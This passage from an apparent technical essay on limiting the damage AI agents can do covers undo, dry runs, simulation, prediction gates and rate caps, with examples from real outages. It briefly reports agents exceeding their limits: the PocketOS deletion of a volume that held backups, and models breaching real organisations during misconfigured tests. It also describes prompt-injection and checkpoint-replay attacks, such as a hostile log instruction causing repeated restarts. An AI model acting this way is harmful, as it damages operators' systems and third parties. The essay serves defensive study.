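Waghmare and Sufi then tried six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program, in 16 scenarios with two text samples each. A Git commit saves a set of changes to a project's history. The documented way to undo a commit worked in the ordinary case but failed in two others. If the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the undo removed the colleague's commit from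 the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk.

The database experiments had a similar problem. An agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the new row. In both the Git and database cases, a check for later changes stopped the undo and preserved the other person's work.

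A more selective undo worked better for changes to existing rows. The system saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held the value the agent had written. This preserved any later changes to that row or to others.

The same precaution would help with the account clean-up. Suppose the company frees a deleted account's username and a new customer takes it. Restoring the old record could then lock out the new customer. A safer restore would check whether the username is still free and refer any conflict to an administrator.

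Recovery can also depend on software that the agent does not control. Waghmare and Sufi wrote drafts in web pages, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in an editor with formatting came back empty in all three browsers. When the page had saved every change on the user's computer, the full draft returned in all three. The browsers ran in different setups, so they may not have caused the differences themselves, but a single reversibility label for "close tab" would still be wrong for some users.

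The test cases were few and chosen to probe particular claims, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often undo fails in practice. They also didn't cover two people writing at the same moment, crashes during recovery, or expired saved copies.

### How long the undo has to last

A restore period helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. In the accounts example, complaints arrive after an average of 14 days, and the share still to come after *t* days is e^(−*t*/14). If the company restores an account only when its owner complains, the length of the restore period determines how many of the 4,000 wronged owners complain too late.

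| Restore period | Share of complaints that arrive too late | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 86.7% | 3,468 |
| 30 days | 11.7% | 469 |
| 60 days | 1.4% | 55 |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 6 |

The average delay would make a 30-day period look generous, since it is more than twice as long, yet it fails about one owner in eight. To find the period that leaves a share *p* of complaints too late, the company can turn the formula around:

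period = 14 × ln(1/*p*).

For *p* = 1%, that gives about 64 days.

The company also needs time to investigate a complaint and restore the account. If that takes seven days, an owner has to complain by day 23 of a 30-day period. About 19% of complaints come later than that, so 774 owners would complain too late to get their accounts back.

However, the company doesn't have to wait for every complaint. After the first few, someone may realise that the selection rule was wrong and restore all the affected accounts together. How long the undo must last then depends on when the company recognises the pattern. It can't count on spotting the pattern if different staff handle the complaints one by one, or if the mistake affects only a few people.

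The 14-day average is probably too low, because people with dormant accounts rarely log in. Someone who uses an account once a year to download a tax statement could discover the deletion eleven months later. For data that people need on a regular cycle, the restore period should cover at least one full cycle. Keeping the data longer has drawbacks, especially if a customer has asked the company to erase it.

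A saved copy can also become corrupted before anyone needs it. If the system regularly overwrites its backup with the current state, an unnoticed mistake will end up in the backup too. In the Azure outage of October 2025, the "last known good" configuration was itself corrupted. Operators should keep copies from several dates, going back further than the longest time they expect a mistake to go unnoticed.

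### What an undo cannot reach

Restoring a system does not change what people learned or did in the meantime. A stranger who has read a contract still knows what it says. A customer who finds their account missing may sign up with a competitor, and restoring the account won't cancel that agreement.

Payments are similar. If the recipient has already moved the money elsewhere, the company may have to cover the loss itself. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" feature for changes that agents make to files, databases and settings, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

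Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat an action it has already taken. Many agent programs save checkpoints of the conversation and working state so that the agent can go back and try again after an error. These checkpoints don't include the bank's records or anyone's inbox. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. When the software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent has no memory of having paid, so it sends Bob another $500.

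Banks often prevent duplicate payments by checking a reference number that the sender attaches to each one. An ordinary program that saved this number would send it again on a retry, and the bank would recognise the duplicate. The agent in the example generates a new number each time, so the bank treats the second transfer as a separate payment. Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services, using one model, Qwen3-32B, in Claude Code. All 10 runs with a restored checkpoint paid twice, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restore.

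A restored checkpoint can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to just after the approval and tells it to use the token on a different customer. This attack worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the token was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens.

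Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated calls or similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that a call would take effect only once. They propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call repeats an earlier one, the system would return the recorded reply instead of running the action again. If the call differs in substance, such as by naming another recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng's team did not build or test this remedy, and the comparing model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) addresses the same problem with a formal specification of how an agent should resume, tests of five frameworks and a working repair for the software that saves the checkpoints.

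## Simulating an action before running it

A simulation can reveal a mistake before the action runs, while even a good undo can only come afterward. The simplest kind of simulation is a list of planned changes, which covers little beyond the action itself. Dry runs, copies of the system and models of a whole network cover progressively more of the action's surroundings. A language model's prediction can cover any effect, even how customers will react, but it isn't guaranteed to match the real system.

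### Listing the planned changes

Terraform is a widely used program that creates, alters and deletes cloud servers and databases to match a written description. Before it changes anything, an operator can have it produce a plan, which compares the description with what exists and lists every item it would create, change or destroy. A plan takes little time and can reveal harmful changes the operator didn't expect. For example, renaming a database in the description can make Terraform delete the old database and create an empty one.

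In the accounts example, the equivalent is a list of the accounts that the agent intends to delete. A gate that checks each call separately sees 200,000 small deletions, whereas the list shows one large job. A person can also inspect a sample. Since the rule is wrong for 2% of the accounts, a random sample of 150 contains at least one wrong account with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

This helps only if something in the record gives the mistake away, such as a recent payment.

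The list of planned changes should come from the tool that will make them, since an agent's own summary may be wrong. Even an accurate list leaves out the consequences, and deleting a production database may take up one line like any other change.

### Dry runs

A dry run passes the action through the real software in a mode that reports what would change without changing anything. It can catch problems that a list misses, such as a malformed value or a company rule that forbids the change. The service's developers do most of the work, because they have to build this mode and make sure that no component takes real action while it is on.

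Services use the term "dry run" for quite different checks. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, offers two. One only prints the request that the user's computer would send. The other runs the request through the server's real checks without saving the result. On Amazon's EC2 cloud service, a dry run only checks whether the caller has permission. A check like that would have passed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's token allowed it.

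A dry run also leaves out whatever other programs do in response to the change. If a billing program cancels a subscription an hour after an account is deleted, a dry run of the deletion won't show the cancellation.

A dry run often differs from the real action by a single argument in the call, so an agent that omits the argument performs the real action. The gate should therefore add the argument itself.

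### Running the action on a copy

Running an action on a copy of the system can reveal effects that nobody thought to list. Microsoft adopted a small version of this for Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to its customers' applications, after a faulty configuration caused the outage of 29 October 2025. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains how this simulation works.

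Each Front Door server has a master process, which loads customers' settings, and worker processes, which handle traffic. When the master crashed in October, it crashed the workers too, and reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about four and a half hours. Microsoft's engineers have since changed the workers so they can keep running if the master crashes. They also designed an extra process called Food Taster, which they expected to have on every server in January 2026.

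Food Taster runs separately from the master and the workers and receives no customer traffic. It loads each new configuration first and completes all the risky processing before it reports a result. The master loads the configuration only after Food Taster returns "Config OK". If Food Taster crashes, the server keeps running with its existing settings. Tiwari and colleagues expected this protection to let Microsoft speed up the rollouts it had slowed after the outage.

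The check uses fairly few resources because Food Taster needs only one more process on a server that already has the right software. But the check only tests whether a configuration loads safely, so a valid configuration that sends visitors to the wrong application would pass.

To test the account clean-up on a copy, the company would have to duplicate the customer database and the programs that respond to changes in it. The copy could reveal side effects that a dry run misses, such as the cancelled subscription, but the company would have to pay for it and protect a second store of personal data. Even a long run would not expose the 4,000 wrong deletions, because the account owners don't use the copy and so wouldn't complain.

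### Modelling the whole network

Testing a change on a copy of one server or database may not show how it affects other machines. For network changes, the open-source tool Batfish reads the routers' configuration files and works out which machines could reach each other after the change. It can catch an edit that looks harmless but would cut off a distant office. Because it models the routers rather than running their software, it can miss bugs in that software.

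Security teams face a similar question when they consider isolating a machine that an attacker may control. Isolation might shut the attacker out, or it might only cut off staff while the attacker moves elsewhere. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) argues that a language model cannot tell from a prompt which will happen, because a mid-sized company can have tens of thousands of machines and over a million recurring connections a day.

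One system uses a graph of which machines log in to which. Loading 24 million login links took 14.2 minutes on one 32-core computer. When an alert arrives, the system condenses the part of the graph around the suspicious machine into 64 numbers, which a trained policy uses to choose the next step. A language model explains the choice, and a person must approve any change to the network.

A gate could use a graph like this to estimate blast radius by counting the machines that depend on the one the agent wants to isolate. However, Vallabhaneni and colleagues use it to choose a step without predicting how that step would change the network. The graph also contains only recorded connections, so a link that staff use once a year may be missing.

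### Predicting the outcome with a language model

A world model is a system that predicts the result of an action. A language model can act as one if it receives a description of the situation and the proposed call, so this method works even for services that offer neither a dry run nor a copy to test on.

ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate 36 sets of tools so that researchers could look for dangerous agent behaviour without building the tools. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures it found could happen in reality. ToolEmu tested agents before deployment, while newer systems predict the outcome of an agent's next action while the agent is working.

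Such predictions are difficult because, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out, a tool call changes hidden state that the agent cannot observe directly. For example, nothing in the PocketOS agent's command showed that the volume also held the backups.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites models that predicted one step ahead with about 99% accuracy in simple text-based simulations with fixed rules, such as household tasks. These models had trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs, which few companies have for their own systems. Errors also accumulate over longer predictions. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a 10-step prediction would be entirely right about 90% of the time, and a 50-step prediction about 61%.

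Commercial software is harder to predict. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo et al., 2025) tested three models, all now old, on websites and desktop programs. The models picked the real next screen from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 50% to 65% of their plans for whole tasks agreed with the software's tutorials.

The two tests differ too much to show how fast accuracy falls with each step. When the models were given the relevant tutorial, their plans agreed with it 85% to 95% of the time. That suggests they had lacked knowledge of the particular software, although a tutorial should be easier to match for a model that has just read it.

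Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of distance more directly in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They asked seven models whether an agent's current action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule, in sequences of up to six actions. Several models detected a much smaller share of violations in later actions than in the first, although the decline was not steady for every model.

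Overall accuracy often hid this decline, because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate and catches none of the risky ones. An operator choosing a predictor should therefore check what share of the risky actions it catches.

### Whether predictions help agents

Accurate predictions don't help if the agent uses them badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a simulator they could consult before acting. It was an exact clone of each task's environment, so its predictions were accurate. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving a box-pushing puzzle.

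With the simulator available, average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its rate rose from 47% to 48%. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four tasks.

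Agents often ran repeated simulations without making progress, or simulated only the action they already favoured. The researchers suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing the results. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested agents on 24 tasks using live tool servers. Some agents planned all their calls with a world model before making any, while the baseline agent acted and adjusted as it went. Planning ahead raised the share of calls that ran without an error from 77.7% to 100%. But the score for fulfilling the user's request fell from 46.8 to between 31.4 and 38.5, depending on the set-up.

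The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because only the baseline agent could recover from surprises, while the others had to follow their plans to the end. A call can also run without an error and still cause harm, as the PocketOS deletion did. Models process text in units called tokens, and the set-up that used the most took 302,000 per task, compared with 49,000 for the baseline.

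Zhao and colleagues ran the test most relevant to gating. They compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could request a prediction as advice, and agents behind a gate that blocked actions with a high predicted risk and prompted the agent to revise them. On HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office tasks, they scored each agent out of 100 on how well it kept to its permissions and on how much of the task it completed.

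| Agent's model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no prediction | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

These results are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. The gate raised the safety score for all four models, while advice raised it for two and lowered it for two. The smallest gain may be noise, because Qwen3.5-27B's score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three baselines without predictions. On simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks confirmed as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three models.

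The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on the office tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

A high safety score can also mean that the agent did very little. When the researchers reversed the predictor's verdicts, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. With the normal gate, Qwen's completion score fell by only 1.2 points, so inactivity probably doesn't explain its safety gain. GLM's completion score fell by 8.4 points, which makes its safety gain harder to interpret.

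Zhao and colleagues also tried running each action on a separate copy instead of predicting its results. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with predictions, but completion fell to 78.3. Testing one action at a time did not prevent violations later in the task.

In some recorded runs, agents treated a prediction of no risk as confirmation and went ahead without further checks. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a confidently wrong predictor can be worse than having no predictor. A gate can reasonably hold a call when a model predicts harm, but it should still run all its other checks when the model predicts no harm.

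### Comparing an action with doing nothing

An action that looks harmless at first may cause damage later, so a simulation has to continue past the action and compare the result with what would have happened without it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) develops such a comparison for agents that learn by trial and error. The method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions leave the world different from a baseline.

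If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes made by other people. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break, as it would have without the agent.

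Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the state after each action with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. But an agent that puts a vase on the belt would escape the penalty, because the vase is still intact one step later. So they also simulate what happens from each state if the agent takes no further action, and the vase breaks only in the simulation where the agent put it on the belt.

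Their measure of the difference, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here *s* is the state after the action, *s*′ is the state after doing nothing, and *S* is the set of all possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot.

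Suppose an account can be active, hidden or erased. From active or hidden, the agent can reach all three states, but from erased it can reach only erased. Erasing an active account therefore makes two of the three states unreachable, and the penalty is

(1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67.

Hiding the account has a penalty of 0, because the agent can still restore it.

Now suppose an automatic job erases hidden accounts the following night. To count this, *R*(*s*; *x*) becomes a weighted average over the states that follow if the agent does nothing more:

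(1 − *γ*) × [*R*(*s*₀; *x*) + *γR*(*s*₁; *x*) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂; *x*) + …],

where *s*₀ is the state now, *s*₁ is the state one day later, and so on, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.9, a hidden account's ability to become active again averages 0.1, because it lasts only for the first day. An account that the agent left alone scores 1. The loss is 0.9 for the active state, 0.9 for the hidden state and 0 for the erased state, so the penalty for hiding the account is

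(0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.60.

The POLAR scoring method could miss this because it looks for a way to undo an action without fully simulating the outcome, and a restore tool exists at the time the agent hides the account.

The value of *γ* determines how much delayed harm counts. A permanent loss that begins after *n* days has *γⁿ* times the weight of an immediate one. At 30 days, that is about 4% if *γ* is 0.9 and 74% if *γ* is 0.99.

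Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in worlds made of a few squares, using a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also calculated reachability between every pair of states, which they say is impractical in more complex worlds. For example, 200,000 accounts with three possible states each have 3^200,000 combinations, a number with more than 95,000 digits. A company would also need to know how its customers and all its other programs would behave.

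The measure would be a poor guide to blast radius here too. If every combination counts equally, the penalty for erasing *k* accounts is 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, which is 0.67 for one account, 0.89 for two, and practically 1 for both ten and 200,000. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which might help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline either. The paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving accounts between two systems could leave customers unable to use either.

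An operator can still make the comparison without the formula. The company could make two copies of its system, hide the accounts in one, advance the clock by 30 days in both and look for differences. This would reveal the automatic erasure, but not the complaints. The canary and control in a staged rollout provide a similar comparison with real customers.

### When the simulation differs from the real system

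The real system can change between the simulation and the action. If the agent lists the dormant accounts on Monday and a manager approves the list on Thursday, some owners may have logged in since. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if its record of the system has changed, but that record doesn't include changes people have made by hand in the meantime. The account deletion tool should check each owner's last login immediately before deleting and skip anyone who has returned. The approval should cover only the accounts on the list, so the agent cannot add new ones.

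A copy can also lack the data that triggers a fault. Suppose deletion fails for one account in 50,000 because of an unusual old record. The full job would hit about four such accounts, but a test copy of 2,000 random accounts has only a 4% chance of containing one. A larger copy helps, as does deliberately including the oldest and most unusual records. The right data may still not be enough. Tiwari and colleagues note that some bugs appear only under a particular combination of customer traffic or configuration changes. Food Taster receives no traffic, so it cannot reproduce faults that depend on it.

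The most dangerous mistake is to leave the test environment connected to real systems. At PocketOS, a stray token created such a connection. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

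Ordinary business tests carry the same risk. A copy of the customer database contains real email addresses, so a rehearsal of the clean-up could send 200,000 real messages. The test environment needs its own credentials, which production systems reject, and a substitute mail server that delivers nothing. It should also block all outgoing connections except those the test requires. Before the agent starts, an operator should check that these barriers work, for example by trying to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment.

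## Limiting how much an action can affect

No simulation catches every mistake, so an operator also has to limit how much damage a wrong action can do. To set a sensible limit, the operator needs to estimate the action's blast radius before it runs.

### Estimating blast radius

The estimate starts with a count of the items the action names. The count should come from the system that holds them, because a request's wording can hide how many it covers. This happened at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. Some of its customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet so that traffic can find them.

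Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new automated job for deleting prefixes that customers no longer wanted. It requested prefixes with a "pending delete" flag but left the flag's value blank, so the server returned all 4,306 customer prefixes and the job began deleting them. Cloudflare's tests missed the fault partly because they covered deletions requested by customers, not automated ones. Counting the results would have shown that the job was about to delete every customer prefix, which a gate that checked only the request would have missed because the query looked routine.

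Next, the operator adds whatever depends on the named items. The Cloudflare job also deleted records that link a prefix to the Cloudflare products handling its traffic. Many customers could restore their prefixes from the dashboard, but about 300 prefixes had lost their settings as well. Engineers finished restoring those at 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after stopping the job. In the accounts example, a dormant account might own a folder that active customers use, so deleting the account would affect people who aren't on the list. Any such count is a minimum, because companies rarely have a record of every dependency.

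Finally, the gate should check whether the action changes something that other systems copy or read, such as a configuration file, an access policy or an email template. Suppose the company keeps its definition of a "dormant" account in a file that a nightly deletion job reads. If an agent edits one line to change the definition from 24 months without a login to 2 months, the job may delete every account that meets the new definition that night. A gate that ranks actions by the number of edits would rank this change below a thousand edits to separate customer records, even though it could affect more customers.

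### Changes that reach every machine at once

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to one database. The company scores web requests by how likely they are to come from bots (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The scoring model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request used to compute the score. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine on its network to keep up with attackers' tactics.

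At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database. The change gave the query access to a second set of tables, so it listed features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that handles traffic crashed instead of ignoring the extra entries. Visitors to many customers' sites saw error pages. For customers on an older version of the software, traffic still got through, but every request got a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away real visitors too.

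The engineers were making the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time, but this did not contain the damage because each new copy of the file went to the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Updated parts of the cluster produced bad files and the other parts produced good ones, so the network kept failing and recovering, and the team at first suspected an attack. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. To estimate a change's blast radius, an operator therefore has to trace how it affects the output of other programs.

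The outage of 5 December started with a security fix. A flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites, exposed some of Cloudflare's customers to attack, so Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were rolling out this change gradually when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They turned the tool off using a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

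Cloudflare's engineers turned off a rule with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, and triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. They had often used the switch, but never on a rule of this type. The change had reached the whole network by 08:48 UTC, one minute after they made it, and requests to sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were failing. Automated alerts prompted the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and it restored service at 09:12. Quick detection shortened the outage but could not reduce the number of sites affected, because the change had already reached them all.

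Google Cloud had a similar outage on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report. Google had released new code for checking usage quotas one region at a time, but nothing during the rollout triggered the faulty part. Two weeks after the release began, a policy change with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed the quota-checking software worldwide. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and the off switch they had prepared was fully in place within 40 minutes. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting software overloaded its database.

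A stage tests new code only if that code runs during the stage. In the accounts example, a first batch without any paid subscriptions could not reveal a fault in how the system cancels them.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and the system could automatically reverse a release if a measurement looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped these safeguards, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan dated 19 December, set out to apply them to configuration too.

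By spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if monitoring detects a problem. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a single setting like the one in December. Most of the company's internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

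Cloudflare also started running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, its service for running customers' code, has several independent copies, including one only for free customers, who receive each change first. A bad change should then affect only a small share of free customers before the system reverses it. This protects paying customers by exposing free ones to faults first, and it may miss faults in features that only paying customers use. Even with staged releases, Workers went through more than 50 deployments in one seven-day period.

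Under the third change, a server that receives a configuration it can't read should now keep using the old one. If the old one isn't available, each service has a fallback, which may be to let traffic through with reduced functionality or to block it. If this rule had been in place in November, the oversized file would probably have made Cloudflare's bot detection somewhat less accurate instead of causing an outage.

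Cloudflare itself is the source of the claim that these measures would have prevented both outages, though the claim fits the causes it described. Introducing the measures was also risky. The job that deleted customers' prefixes in February was part of the same programme, as engineers were using it to replace a risky manual process with an automatic one. Changes to the address database still took effect immediately, and the safeguards Cloudflare was building for it were not yet in place.

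### When a slow change does harm

Cloudflare had reasons to make changes everywhere within seconds. The React flaw allowed attackers to run code on a server without logging in, and TechInformed (2025) reported that React's developers had given it the maximum severity rating of 10.0. If a company rolls out protection against such a flaw over two days, the last customers to receive it stay exposed for two days. Delaying every global change would therefore also cause harm, most of which would not show up in a chart of failed requests.

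However, the December outage is weaker evidence for making changes quickly than it first appears. Cloudflare was already releasing the protection in stages, and the change that went everywhere at once turned off an internal tool that had no effect on customer traffic. Turning the tool off more slowly might have delayed the protection a little, but leaving it on gave attackers no advantage. Cloudflare concluded in December that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary".

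Gergely, in *The Pulse*, objects that staged configuration takes a lot of work to build and then slows every deployment, which he thinks makes little sense for smaller companies that need to develop their products quickly. That seems right for a system like Snapstone, but small companies can still use limits that take less work to build. For example, a narrower token would have protected PocketOS without slowing any releases.

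Operators also need a way to act everywhere at once when something is going wrong. Congdon (2025), an engineer commenting on Google's report, concludes that kill switches are necessary but can't replace trying new code gradually. The December outage showed that a kill switch is itself a global change and can put a system into a state it has never been in before. The safest change to exempt from staging is probably a return to a configuration that recently ran without trouble, using a switch the operator has already tried on that kind of setting. An agent should not get the exemption just because it calls its change urgent.

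### Limits on a single agent

An operator can limit an agent's tool calls in much the same way that Cloudflare's engineers limit changes to their own network. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes these limits as nested layers: a sandbox around the agent's process, then restrictions on its files and network access, then limits on how often it can call a service and how much it can spend. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage the agent can do. However, a tighter sandbox also prevents useful work.

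Narrow credentials limit which systems an agent can reach, but not how much it does there. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. A hostile instruction hidden in a log could make it restart the service repeatedly. Each restart is within the agent's permissions, but together they keep the service offline.

The RATION system checks both individual calls and running totals. Before a task begins, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as $200 per transfer or three emails in total. A conventional program then checks every call against these limits and blocks any that would exceed them.

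Most requests don't mention such limits, so RATION also learns what is normal from past runs of similar tasks. It sets thresholds for the number of calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outside party, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs, so about one ordinary run in twenty would exceed it. When a run reaches a threshold, RATION therefore holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half, rather than stopping the agent.

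These thresholds won't stop an agent that is confidently wrong. If the threshold starts at 20 changes, five rounds of reconsidering raise it to

20 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 152.

For a task unlike any in its records, RATION allows every available tool and uses the highest thresholds from any known task type. Waghmare and Sufi instead put unknown tools in the strictest class. Their approach is safer for a job like the account clean-up, which a company may run only once.

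Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. On DTap, the hardest of their four benchmarks, the average share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three it fell to at most 1.4%, and agents still completed most of their ordinary work. These results reflect all of RATION's rules together, including its blocks on unauthorised recipients and tools. They provide little evidence of how well RATION handles honest mistakes, such as a faulty rule for choosing dormant accounts, where the user has asked for exactly what the agent is doing.

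### Why a cap per call protects little

Suppose the company's deletion tool accepts at most 100 accounts per call and the agent makes 60 calls an hour. It deletes 6,000 accounts an hour, so it finishes all 200,000 in

200,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 33 hours.

By then, about 4,000 owners have lost an account they wanted. Most have had less than a day to notice, because the agent deletes the accounts throughout the run. If the job takes *T* days, the expected share of wronged owners who have complained when it ends is

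1 − (14/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/14)).

For *T* = 1.39 days, that is about 4.8%, or 192 complaints. More than 90% of the complaints arrive too late to stop anything.

The company could do better by halting the job as soon as someone notices a pattern in the complaints. If that happens at the 20th complaint, the agent will have run for about 10.6 hours and deleted roughly 64,000 accounts, nearly 1,300 of them wrongly.

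Slowing the agent to a tenth of its speed, or 600 accounts an hour, reduces the damage only by a factor of about three, because complaints also arrive more slowly. The 20th complaint then arrives after about 34 hours, when the agent has deleted about 20,400 accounts.

The February outage at Cloudflare did less damage because its effects appeared quickly. The job withdrew about 1,100 prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw every prefix on its list. Customers' sites became unreachable soon after each deletion, so working through the list gradually saved about three-quarters of the prefixes. Cloudflare also plans a circuit breaker that automatically stops withdrawals or deletions when they happen too fast or too broadly.

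An automatic stop can take effect before anyone complains. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends giving agents that manage networks a budget for tool calls, text, time and risk. When the budget runs out, the agent has to stop, hand the problem to someone else or undo its changes. A cap of 5,000 deletions a day would stop the account clean-up after 50 calls. But if the allowance renews every morning, the job still finishes in 40 days, even if nobody has looked at the results.

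### Separate groups of targets

A company can also divide the accounts so that no single credential reaches them all. If there are 20 groups of 10,000 and the gate issues each group's credential only when work on that group begins, the faulty rule could wrongly delete the accounts of about 200 owners before the agent needs access to the next group. Unlike a daily cap, this protection doesn't depend on counting correctly. Even if a query returns every account by mistake, the agent can't delete accounts outside the current group.

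How the company forms the groups affects what it can learn from them. If it assigns accounts at random, the first group should contain about the same share of mistakes as the rest. If it starts with the oldest accounts, it may miss mistakes that affect only newer ones. Either way, as with a test copy, the company should deliberately include rare cases, such as large business customers' accounts.

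The groups also can't share dependencies. If the nightly job reads one definition of "dormant" for all 20 groups, editing that definition affects every group at once. Each group would need its own copy of the definition and its own credentials.

### Limiting what nobody has yet been able to see

Caps per call and per day treat all actions alike, whether their effects appear in a minute or a month. For slow effects, it is more useful to limit the number of actions whose effects can't be seen yet. The gate counts each action when it runs and removes it from the count once enough time has passed for problems to show. If the count reaches the limit, the agent has to wait.

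Suppose the company treats each deletion as unobserved for 14 days, the average delay before a complaint. Each limit would then have the following consequences, ignoring the few hours the deletions take.

| Most unobserved deletions at once | Expected wrong deletions before the first wait ends | Length of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 7.6 years |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.5 years |
| 20,000 | 400 | 18 weeks |
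| 50,000 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |

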